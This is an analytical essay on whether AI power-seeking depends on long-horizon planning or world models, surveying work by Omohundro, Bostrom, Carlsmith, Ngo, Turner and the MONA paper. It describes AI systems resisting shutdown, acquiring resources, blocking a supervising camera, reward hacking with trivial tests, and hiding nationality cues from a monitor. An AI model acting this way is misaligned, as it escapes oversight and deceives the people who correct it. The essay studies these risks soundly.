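# Planning, World Models and the Possibility of Power-Seeking in AI

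## The question and the ideas it depends on

An AI system seeks power instrumentally when it acquires or protects resources, influence or its own continued operation because these help it reach some further goal. A software agent running a long computation might rent more computers than its users intended, or interfere with a scheduled shutdown, so that the computation can finish. Researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether advanced systems will behave this way. A narrower question is whether this behaviour requires planning over long periods, a model of the world that can predict outcomes the system has never observed, both, or neither. The answer affects which systems deserve attention and what developers could usefully restrict or measure.

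Few authors ask the question in exactly these words. Most state the conditions under which they expect power-seeking, and readers have to infer from those conditions which capacity the authors consider decisive.

### Instrumental convergence

The debate starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, including power. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He works through his usual example, a chess robot, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation. If the robot picks its actions by how much good chess they lead to, any action that ends with it being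 switched off scores very low, because it could then play no more games. The robot will therefore try to prevent being switched off, even though survival is not part of its goal. More space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, so the robot also has reason to acquire those.

Omohundro put almost no limits on architecture, and his argument covered neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms alike. When he explained why systems would want to clarify their own goals, however, he did require that a system have at least a modest ability to predict the results of its actions and draw conclusions from those predictions. The chess example seems to need this ability too, since a robot that reasons its way to resisting the off switch must have something inside it that connects the switch with the games it would miss. This condition is easy to overlook. Responsible Intelligent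 Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post from Utrecht University, took the argument to be about the kinds of AI system that already existed, whereas Omohundro claimed in the talk that systems would converge on this behaviour once learning and self-improvement had made them powerful enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that some instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with very different aims file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims. An explicit step in his argument is that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the instrumental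 reasons they have. But he defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which combines the capacities that the present question distinguishes.

Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the thesis as saying that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and hence will pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the two claims joined by "hence": that power is useful for the relevant range of goals, and that superintelligent agents will actually pursue what is useful. Whether power is useful depends on an agent's goals and environment, but whether the agent pursues it also depends on its cognitive capacities, that is, on what it can work out or has learned to do. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) does not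 establish the second claim, since it concludes only that a chess player facing shutdown *should* try to stay on.

### Power, and three ways of coming to hold it

Power here means whatever helps an agent reach a wide range of goals in its environment. This wording is close to Carlsmith's in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Typical examples are money, computing resources, influence over people and continued operation, but what counts depends on the setting. Bostrom observes, for example, that an agent may have little reason to collect raw matter if it lacks the technology to turn it into anything useful.

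An AI system could become powerful by three routes. It could pursue power as a means to some other goal, if that goal is large enough in scale for power to help. It could want power for its own sake, perhaps because training rewarded it for amassing resources and this became its goal. Or it could gain power without aiming for it, as when people hand over decisions for convenience, or when a trading system makes a fortune without understanding what money does in society. The question of required capacities concerns power as a means, because the other two routes do not require the system to discover that power is useful.

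These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. People save money for further ends, but evolution has also given them a fairly direct taste for status and influence, so it is difficult to say how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about the uses of power. The difficulty is sharper for trained systems. Suppose training rewards a system for finishing tasks, and gathering spare resources early tends to help it finish them. The system may come out of training with a habit of gathering resources but no representation of why the habit works. The habit exists because it served a further goal during training, but nothing the system computes when it acts need refer to that goal. Whether this counts as instrumental power-seeking depends on how one reads "because" in the definition, and some of the disagreement about planning is about how to read that word.

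### Policies, world models and planning

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a conditional probability, π(action | history, task), where the history contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. A reflex, a lookup table and an hour of deliberation could all produce the same policy, so we can't infer how an agent computes its actions from its policy alone.

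A world model is information inside a system that predicts how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Zhu concedes that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Zhu also distinguishes two kinds of model, and the difference matters a great deal for power-seeking. Some models take the agent's action as an input and estimate p(next observation | history, action), which is what the agent will see if it takes that action. Others estimate only p(next observation | history), which is what tends to come next. A model that learns from passive video is of the second kind. It averages over whatever the people in the videos did, and Zhu notes that this limits its use for planning. Such a model might predict that a cup at the edge of a table will soon be on the floor, without predicting what will happen if the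 agent moves the cup.

Simulating outcomes means running a world model forward on situations the system has not observed. Machine-learning researchers often call this imagination. In course slides at the University of Alberta, for instance, Machado asks whether an agent can learn how the world works and then "imagine what we would do in different situations".

Planning means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted outcomes and choosing among them by some criterion. In one version that Zhu describes, the agent considers sequences of H actions, uses its model to predict where each would lead, and selects the one predicted to end closest to the goal. It then takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again, which limits the damage from errors in the model. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning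 (the training of agents by reward), defines planning more broadly, as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. By that definition, an agent can do all its planning in advance by practising in simulation, and then follow the resulting policy when it acts.

On either definition, planning uses predictions that come from a model. Planning in the usual sense therefore already includes a world model, so the question "Planning or a world model?" is slightly misleading.

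Planning can also combine steps whose outcomes the agent already knows. In a maze experiment in the textbook chapter, agents of a design called Dyna-Q had to find a goal in a maze of 47 positions. Each agent kept a table of what had followed every action it had tried, and between real moves it made a number of practice updates from that table. An agent with no practice updates, which learned only from direct experience (researchers call this model-free learning), took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. An agent with five updates per move took about five episodes, and one with fifty took three. The planning agents queried the table only about actions they had already taken. They improved by linking these familiar steps, sometimes into routes they had not yet followed from end to end.

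The horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect an agent's choice or its training signal. The H in Zhu's procedure is a horizon on choice. In training, designers often set a more gradual horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. The maze agents had a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward fifty steps further off counted for about 8 percent as much (0.95 to the power of 50). The horizon matters for power-seeking because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, so it doesn't apply to a myopic agent, whose choices depend only on immediate outcomes.

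### Which component is missing

Most existing artefacts do not seek power, and two definitions from Carlsmith's report help identify what each one lacks. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and carries those plans out. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, a strategically aware planner could answer, about as well as a person, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use the same models to make its plans.

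Carlsmith's central example of agentic planning is a person who works out how to travel from New York to San Francisco and then goes. He contrasts this with pulling a hand off a hot stove. He does not require the system to use any particular algorithm, only to do something close enough to agentic planning that the same predictions hold. The definitions apply to familiar cases roughly as follows.

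| System | Selects actions by their predicted outcomes | Models what power over people and the real world would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| AlphaGo and MuZero (game-playing programs) | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes, in some designs | Probably not |
| Text predictor such as GPT-3 | Unclear | Possibly |
| Person planning a trip | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, but its model covers only the game of Go. No sequence of moves in that model corresponds to buying hardware or disabling an off switch, so a deeper search would only make it better at Go. AlphaGo could be said to seek power within the game, since a strong position is useful for many continuations. This fits the definition, but it is not the kind of power-seeking that people worry about. MuZero learns its model of the game, whereas AlphaGo's designers supplied the rules, but the same limit applies.

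The text predictor is harder to classify. Its training text is full of money, politics and people switching machines off, so the system may have absorbed a broad model of such things. But it may not select outputs for the sake of their effects. Carlsmith says that a system which writes an excellent business plan on request has not thereby planned anything in his sense. He adds that something like agentic planning could still go on inside a predictor as it generates text, and that the text alone need not reveal it. For a similar reason, he leaves AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft over long time spans, as an open question. His examples date from 2021. Zhu describes present language models as systems that developers train first on next-token prediction and then with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that can use tools and solve problems interactively. The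 "unclear" in the table therefore cannot be applied to these models without fresh evidence.

The traveller has both properties but does not try to take over an airline. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning does not require long-term objectives, and a traveller who only needs a ticket has little reason to acquire more than the fare. So a system might lack any of at least four components: a model of what its own actions bring about, enough breadth in that model to include real-world power, the use of the model to select actions, and a goal with a long enough horizon for power to help achieve it. Carlsmith lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He also allows that the case for power-seeking might be restated in terms of how training generalises, with less reference to agency and objectives, although he thinks it is strongest when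 it relies on something like agentic planning.

### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

A capacity can "matter" for power-seeking in several ways, which authors do not always distinguish. It is necessary if no system without it seeks power instrumentally, and sufficient if every system with it does. It is merely helpful if it makes power-seeking more likely, faster or more effective, but systems without it can still seek power. Each claim requires different evidence. A single clear case of instrumental power-seeking in a system that cannot plan far ahead would refute the view that long-horizon planning is necessary. AlphaGo is already a counterexample to the view that planning is sufficient, at least for power outside the game. A finding that better planners seek power more often would show at most that planning helps. Planning helped in this sense in the textbook maze, where the agent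 without a model also learned to reach the goal efficiently but took longer to learn.

Bostrom uses two of these readings in his paper. In the abstract, he writes that agents will pursue convergent goals as long as they possess "a sufficient level of intelligence", which sounds like a threshold. In the body, he makes the more modest claim that recognition becomes more likely as intelligence rises. Carlsmith, discussing how capable a system must be before its power-seeking could threaten humanity, doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient, and says that his own leans towards being necessary rather than sufficient. The same caution seems right for planning and world models, since both come in degrees.

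### A hall and four rooms

A small example illustrates these distinctions. From its starting point, an agent can enter a closed room, which it can never leave, or a hall with doors to three other rooms, each of which it also cannot leave once inside. The agent has more power in the hall than in the closed room, because from the hall it can still end up in any of the three rooms.

An agent that walks into the hall might have compared the four possible endings and preferred one that is reached through the hall. It could also be following a fixed rule to turn left at the start, where left happens to lead to the hall. Someone who watched a single run would see the same steps in both cases.

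## The case that long-horizon planning is decisive

On one view, only the agent that compared the four endings before it walked into the hall was seeking power instrumentally. The agent that always turns left gained the same power but was not after it. The argument for this view runs:

1. Power costs something now and pays off later.
2. Only a system that gives weight to later outcomes has anything to gain from that trade.
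3. Choosing present actions by their later outcomes is long-horizon planning.
4. So a system without long-horizon planning does not seek power instrumentally.

This argument combines conditions that several authors place on power-seeking, though no single author puts it this way. Some of its steps are much less doubtful than others.

### How much later, and who looks ahead

The benefits of power come later almost by definition, but the delay can be short. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into them. Suppose the hacking takes nine minutes and yields ten machines that share the work evenly. A job that would have taken ten minutes still takes ten, nine for hacking and one for computing, but an hour-long job finishes in fifteen. "Long-horizon" therefore has to mean long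 enough to get the power and use it, and a fast system may need very little time for either. Carlsmith does expect that acquiring power on a large scale would usually take some patience.

Human history is a difficult case for the view that great power requires great foresight. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, points out that our species took over the planet without anybody strategising across centuries. Many individuals extended their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, and the gains accumulated. Each of them presumably looked ahead to some extent, so the example doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, but it suggests that people can contribute to a process that extends far beyond their own planning horizons.

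The argument is weakest where it assumes that a system whose actions are chosen for their later outcomes must itself be planning, because training can do the choosing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a kind of planning implicit in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training approximately finds the actions that lead to the highest total reward over a whole episode. The trained system might then take those actions without repeating the calculation. A defender can reply that such a system has only a habit, which does not count on a strict reading of "because" in the definition. The argument is stronger in unfamiliar situations, where training has not already settled what to do and something has to connect the present action with its later use.

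### The conditions Carlsmith and Ngo set

Carlsmith's 2025 essay breaks this "something" into parts. He lists what would be required in the most typical cases of AI systems that "go rogue", meaning that they seek power in harmful ways nobody intended. The system must be able to search over plans and choose between them by some criterion. Its behaviour in the case in question must result from that search, so writing a good business plan on request is not enough. It must then stick to the plan rather than abandon it for other priorities. The search must include at least one power-seeking option, which requires a model of the world good enough to show how the system could gain power and what it could use that power for. Finally, the system must care at least a little about bringing about some outcome, over a long enough period to gain the power and use it.

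Ngo had earlier proposed six abilities that together make a system goal-directed. Self-awareness means that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means that it considers a wide range of sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Consequentialism means that it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale means that effects far away or far in the future can alter the choice. Coherence means that the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, and flexibility means that it revises the plan as circumstances change. The two lists match fairly well.

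| Carlsmith's condition | What it concerns | Closest of Ngo's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | Planning | Planning |
| Behaviour that results from planning | Planning | None |
| Coherent execution | Carrying out plans | Coherence |
| Consideration of power-seeking options | Modelling, and the breadth of the search | Self-awareness, planning |
| Concern for consequences | Motivation | Consequentialism |
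| A long enough time horizon | Motivation | Scale |

Flexibility has no direct counterpart in Carlsmith's list. More importantly, both authors separate the ability to make long plans from concern about distant outcomes, which the term "long-horizon planning" conflates. A system might be able to draft a twenty-year strategy but care only about today's task, or it might care about the next century but be unable to think more than a step ahead. Neither system has much use for power as a means, but the reasons differ, and a developer would have to do different things to keep each one that way.

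The lists also imply that a system can fail to seek power for reasons unrelated to planning. Ngo imagines an AI trained on abstract third-person data, whose highly sophisticated model of the world does not include itself. However far ahead such a system looked, it would not recognize that being switched off interferes with its goals. So Carlsmith and Ngo support the claim that planning is one of several conditions for power-seeking in the typical case, but not the stronger claim that it is the decisive one. Ngo also treats all six abilities as matters of degree, and allows that a system that wants power for its own sake could lack many of them.

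Even a system that meets all six of Carlsmith's conditions may leave power alone, because seeking it has to be the better choice overall. Carlsmith compares the system's best power-seeking option with its best alternative. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be that the system seeks power when

p(G − C) − (1 − p)L > S

where p is the chance of success, G is how much the system values the power it would gain, C is how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, L is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and S is how good the best alternative looks. His example is an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about lying and stealing, how much she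 fears being caught, and how much she likes her present job.

A longer horizon raises G, since there is more time to use what one has gained, but it can also raise L and S. An employee thinking about the next thirty years has a whole career to lose, so he may find the theft less tempting than one thinking only about next month. Carlsmith observes that this complication doesn't arise in the classic arguments, because they assume an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many different methods. Then p is close to 1, so the risk of failure hardly matters, and the system can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. It then needs only to see some advantage in having the power. For weaker systems, he thinks it is much less clear that the incentives will favour power-seeking.

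### Power as protection against surprises

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) offer a reason to tie power more closely to planning. They treat the kind of power that agents can be expected to seek as the robustness of their plans to surprises. If two people take a bus to the airport, the one who can also afford a taxi has more power, because a breakdown won't stop her. Her money matters here only because it lets her change plans. The hall with three doors is useful in the same way. If one door jams, an agent that would be happy with any of the rooms can try the other two.

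This explains why distant goals call for power and near ones often don't. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home can foresee every step and needs nothing in reserve. Chess players near the end of a game can often calculate the remaining moves, but in the opening they try to control the centre because they don't know what the opponent will do later.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that seeking power in this sense takes at least four capacities. The agent must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be. It must judge how easily a plan could fail. It must work backwards from the goal to what the goal requires. It must then break those requirements down further until it finds the weak points. The traveller who does this notices that the bus and the taxi both depend on traffic, while the train depends on track maintenance.

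All four are part of planning as they understand it, but the traveller also needs a model of breakdowns and traffic jams that have not happened. A traveller with a perfect forecast would not need taxi money on a day when the bus was going to run. Reserves are valuable to planners who know their predictions may be wrong, so better prediction could in some cases reduce the need for power.

Levinstein and Rushing also do not think that long-horizon planners will generally seize resources. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of π as possible might try to own chip factories, but it might do better to preserve an economy that makes chips, improves them and recovers from disasters. Which position is robust depends on the goal and on what else the agent can do. On their account, planning makes some form of power-seeking likely, but we cannot tell from this which form to expect. They are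 therefore agnostic about whether advanced AI would seek the kind of control over resources that threatens people, and they put the chance of power-seeking that endangers humanity at 25 percent.

### Banning the planner or shortening its training

If long-horizon planning is the source of the danger, one response is to avoid building systems that have it. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argued for this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*. Their proposal concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind, they argued, would have reason to secure its rewards by taking control away from humans. Safety tests would give little reassurance, because such an agent could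 recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They concluded that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

The proposal depends on the words "sufficiently capable" as well as on a long planning horizon. AlphaGo looks many moves ahead but isn't dangerous. The proposal concerns systems that plan over a long horizon and also know enough about the world to recognise a test or interfere with their overseers.

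MONA, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a less drastic response. It leaves the agent's knowledge and abilities in place and shortens the span over which training rewards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its present reward plus the expected sum of its later ones. Under MONA, it learns to pick the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

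where s is the present situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the future. No later reward enters the sum. The overseer must also judge by foresight, without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour, but mostly of the kinds that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. Their theoretical argument also applies to power. An agent has an incentive to control something in its environment if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. Under MONA, they stop at the immediate reward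 and the overseer's approval, so the agent gains nothing in training by arranging the future to suit itself. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

The paper's experiments compare the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, a model given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA models earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

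In another setting, the same language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its own summaries. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. Each correct decision scored 1 point and each incorrect one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA models scored about 0.4. Models with ordinary training scored higher and almost never triggered a monitor that looked for references to nationality. They had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when making the decision.

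The setting closest to power-seeking is Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid in which an agent can disable its own supervision. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the detour can never cost more than half a point, but blocking the camera earns nothing at the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that the original team released:

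| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Another version of this experiment better separates the effect of planning from that of the world model. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agents' behaviour exactly from the rules of the grid, so every agent had the same perfect model of it. They kept the overseer's approval the same and varied only how many steps ahead the agents planned. With short horizons the agents behaved as intended, and with longer ones they blocked the camera. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the problem appeared only at longer horizons. A complete model of how to escape supervision was not enough to produce the behaviour unless the horizon was also long enough relative to the length of the scheme. The grid is a very small world,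 though, and nobody has run an equally clean comparison on a system that has to learn its own model of a complicated one.

Shortening the horizon guarantees less than these results might suggest. An agent can take the first step of a long scheme without planning the rest if that step is rewarded on its own. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 while one that looks one step ahead earns 91. A model might also pursue long schemes because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. The approval signal can fail as well. When the researchers based approval in the loan setting on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden references to nationality returned. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. The best run showed no camera-blocking, but the agent did what was intended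 only 11.9 percent of the time. Those were small pilot runs, and too little training probably explains much of the failure.

A result in the MONA paper also counts against the original argument. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval is ideal, an agent trained to look one step ahead behaves as well as the best possible long-horizon agent. If the best long-term policy in some environment involves stockpiling resources, the myopic agent will stockpile them too, without considering anything beyond the present step, because the overseer has already considered the later consequences. A short horizon prevents only power-gathering whose purpose the overseer doesn't see. That may be the kind that matters most for safety, but the result shows that an agent can acquire power for a long-term purpose when the overseer has done all the long-term planning.

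### Whether training reaches far enough ahead

Language models spend most of their early training predicting text, which gives them no reward for the later effects of a prediction. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens an action according to how much it contributed to the final reward. In a long task, much of that contribution may come through the action's effects on the world, such as gaining access that is used later, while in a short task the action's immediate merits count for more.

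This suggests watching three quantities: the share of training that goes to reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving the tasks require. Generality matters because a model trained on one narrow type of long task might learn to choose actions by their consequences only in tasks of that type. Increases in all three should push models towards choosing actions for their outcomes. An early sign might be mild, such as a model starting a job by logging into every server it will need.

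Text prediction probably provides some protection. It comes first in training and seems to leave strong habits. Acting like a decent, helpful person also rarely lowers a model's score on a mathematics problem, so later training creates little pressure to remove that tendency. But commercial incentives work against this protection, since companies, as Carlsmith notes, want AI that can carry out a week-long coding project or help a business grow over five years. Even if training rewarded actions for their later effects, the model might not care about those effects, because a collection of habits could earn the same rewards.

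Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, doubts that training episodes will be long enough to produce the most dangerous goals. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in June 2026, he said that developers would not run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes, and that a week or a month was the most he expected. The default prediction is then a system that grabs whatever reward it can within that time, whereas a system that wanted to take over the world would need goals with a significantly longer horizon. Shah accepts that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, so he considers the danger plausible, but he does not expect it by default.

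One reply is that the spans are growing. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the actions of long-running models may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can run for weeks on a task after training on much shorter ones. The reply also looks somewhat stronger than it is because the host, Wiblin, misleadingly summarized Shah's view in the episode description. Wiblin wrote that developers run reinforcement learning over "a week at most" for now, but Shah was guessing at a future limit and put it as high as a month, so training episodes of two or three weeks would contradict the summary but not Shah's guess.

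Ngo replies that, whatever the length of training, he expects AI systems to learn goals in terms of general concepts, which can extend to situations far larger than those in which the systems learned them. Humans evolved in small groups with no selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some people now devote their lives to effects they will never see. An AI's goals might similarly come to have no time limit. Carlsmith adds that this could happen even to a well-meant goal, if a system came to understand "harmlessness" as including the prevention of harm in the distant future. Neither shows that this will happen, and Shah would presumably agree that it could.

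Shah's doubt also applies only to ambitions on the scale of taking over the world. A system whose only goal was a high score at the end of the week could still have good reason to rent servers, obtain a password or postpone a shutdown, and a week is plenty of time to do any of these.

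## The case that modelling consequences is decisive

A system given a week to do a job will deliberately rent servers only if its model of the world includes servers and predicts that more of them would finish the job sooner. Programs that play chess and Go have searched many moves ahead for decades and have never tried to rent servers. They have goals, since they favour winning over losing, and within the game the best of them plan far better than people do. On the view that modelling is decisive, they don't seek power in the world because their models don't include operators, off switches or money. A system whose model did include them would, on this view, need only a modest amount of planning to seek power.

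A Go program's model of the game contains little. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the nine rules that determine which board position can follow which fit on one page of code, although AlphaGo needs large neural networks to work out good play from them.

A variation on the Camera Dropbox experiment could test this view. Farquhar and colleagues gave every agent the same complete model and varied the horizon. The reverse experiment would give every agent a long horizon but leave the camera out of some agents' models. Those agents would expect to score twice by pushing both boxes into the hole, so they would have no reason to make the detour to block the camera. Deliberate camera-blocking in that grid therefore needs both the model and the horizon. If modelling is decisive, it must be because it is the one that real systems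 have lacked.

The history of game programs only partly supports the claim that modelling consequences is decisive, because these programs lack more than a model of the wider world. AlphaGo can output only moves, and its score depends only on the game. Both would still be true if its designers added a perfect model of the data centre where it runs.

Developers may also build the missing model without intending to. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could also model real-world power accurately. If so, developers can't build a system that good at strategy without also giving it strategic awareness.

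### Whether AI systems would recognise the same kinds of power

Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, questions a different assumption, that very capable systems will model the world much as people do. Wang calls this the anthropomorphic assumption. It is an unexamined premise of many arguments about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Without it, it is unclear whether AGIs would pursue the kinds of power the literature emphasises, or any kind we would recognise.

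The argument is plausible because an agent acts on what its model represents as useful, which may differ from what is actually useful. Money helps people because other people accept it, so a system with no concept of payment might never treat a full bank account as a resource. A system that modelled a data centre only as flows of heat and electricity might ignore the owner's password and take great care to control the cooling water.

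Wang does not conclude that such systems would be safe. They might find kinds of power that no existing list includes, and people would then be protecting the wrong things, such as passwords, while the system took control of others, such as water. Wang therefore wants researchers to work on "world model alignment" as well as the more familiar problem of value alignment. On this account, a system's model clearly affects which form its power-seeking takes, but it is less clear that an unfamiliar model would stop the system from seeking power at all.

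Language models are a poor fit for Wang's argument because they learn from human text. To predict the next line of a contract or a ransom note, a model has to keep track of what money, ownership and threats do. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system and, in discussing it, give a more general reason to expect a model to use words as people do. The same words appear in paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, so a model that gave them a private meaning would need a more complicated account of the data and would probably predict it less well. They treat this as a premise for researchers to test in any real system.

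In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less reassured by human training data. A weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud, and he expects most ways of imitating humans extremely well to involve something complex and alien. So a system might use human categories to predict people and different ones to choose its own actions. This gives Wang's argument some support, but not much, because a system that can work out what a million dollars would do for a person with a given aim has most of what it needs to work out what the money would do for its own aim. Wang's argument seems stronger for systems that learn mainly from sensors or simulators.

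### Effective answers that contain agents

Some writers go further and hold that a good enough predictor of what works is dangerous even if it is not an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay, argues this through a story about a text predictor that has no desires or memory and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought before each output. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever comes back.

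The model could have given this answer without a hidden motive. Its training text would have shown that language models can write simple programs, and running many such programs is a reasonable way to try many ideas. The user reads the script and decides not to run it. If run, it might only have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model would have detected that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to fix this. The script would have grown into a tree of programs spread across a cluster of machines, until one branch set up a shared database and shut the others down. The tree would then have acquired resources and removed its rivals, even though each copy of the model had only answered the question it was given.

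In the essay's terms, the danger comes from "optimality", meaning that training made the model good at finding effective answers. Building an agent is a very effective answer, so banning agents would not help much. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling another model. If the user asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the advice may include a technology that could kill everyone.

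However, the essay concedes that the tree of programs could count as an agent, and that even the original answer took some account of what the script would do. It also concedes that the model is not a pure predictor, because its developers had tuned it to answer as well as it can. A system trained only to continue ordinary text would be more likely to give people's usual answer, which is to buy the paperclips.

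The story is more convincing as a point about how hard each part is to build. The model is a research breakthrough, while the loop that turns it into an agent has fewer than ten lines. If planning is that easy to add to a good predictor, then the predictor is the hard part, which is probably the best reason for calling modelling decisive. Companies also add the loop on purpose. Bengio and colleagues (2025) observed that the leading ones were concentrating on systems that act, plan and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people can do.

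### The world fixes which plans work, but something must choose

Bensinger argues that the danger lies in plans themselves. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Carrying it out, he argues, would very probably kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at something so difficult usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes potential threats, and humans are both a resource and a potential threat. If he is right, a device that only picked out working plans would be dangerous whether or not it was self-aware or counted as an "agent".

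Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, replied in January 2026 with *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action. He grants that the world determines which plans work. Suppose someone stands in a long hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. They can't eat both fruits within the next minute, whatever they think or want, but the hallway doesn't determine which door they take.

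Turner represents the choice as a function f, which takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. Anyone who says that the danger lies in the task itself is assuming that

f(Plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success

A system could follow a different rule, such as taking the most promising plan among the safe ones. It would succeed less often, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax:

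tax = (success probability of the best plan) − (success probability of the best safe plan)

If the best plan would work 90 percent of the time and the best safe plan 70 percent, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax is a fact about the world, but whether a system chooses the safe plan anyway depends on the system. The danger would come entirely from the task only if no safe plan could succeed, and Turner does not think Bensinger claims this.

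Turner also argues that Bensinger has changed the subject, because instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals* and Bensinger's claim is about most successful *plans*. "Most plans" is undefined until someone specifies how likely each plan is to come up. Weighting plans by their length is one option, but it assumes something about how AI systems find plans, and a system averse to lying would settle on different ones. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* raised the related difficulty that training is closer to sampling simple networks that fit the training data than to sampling random plans.

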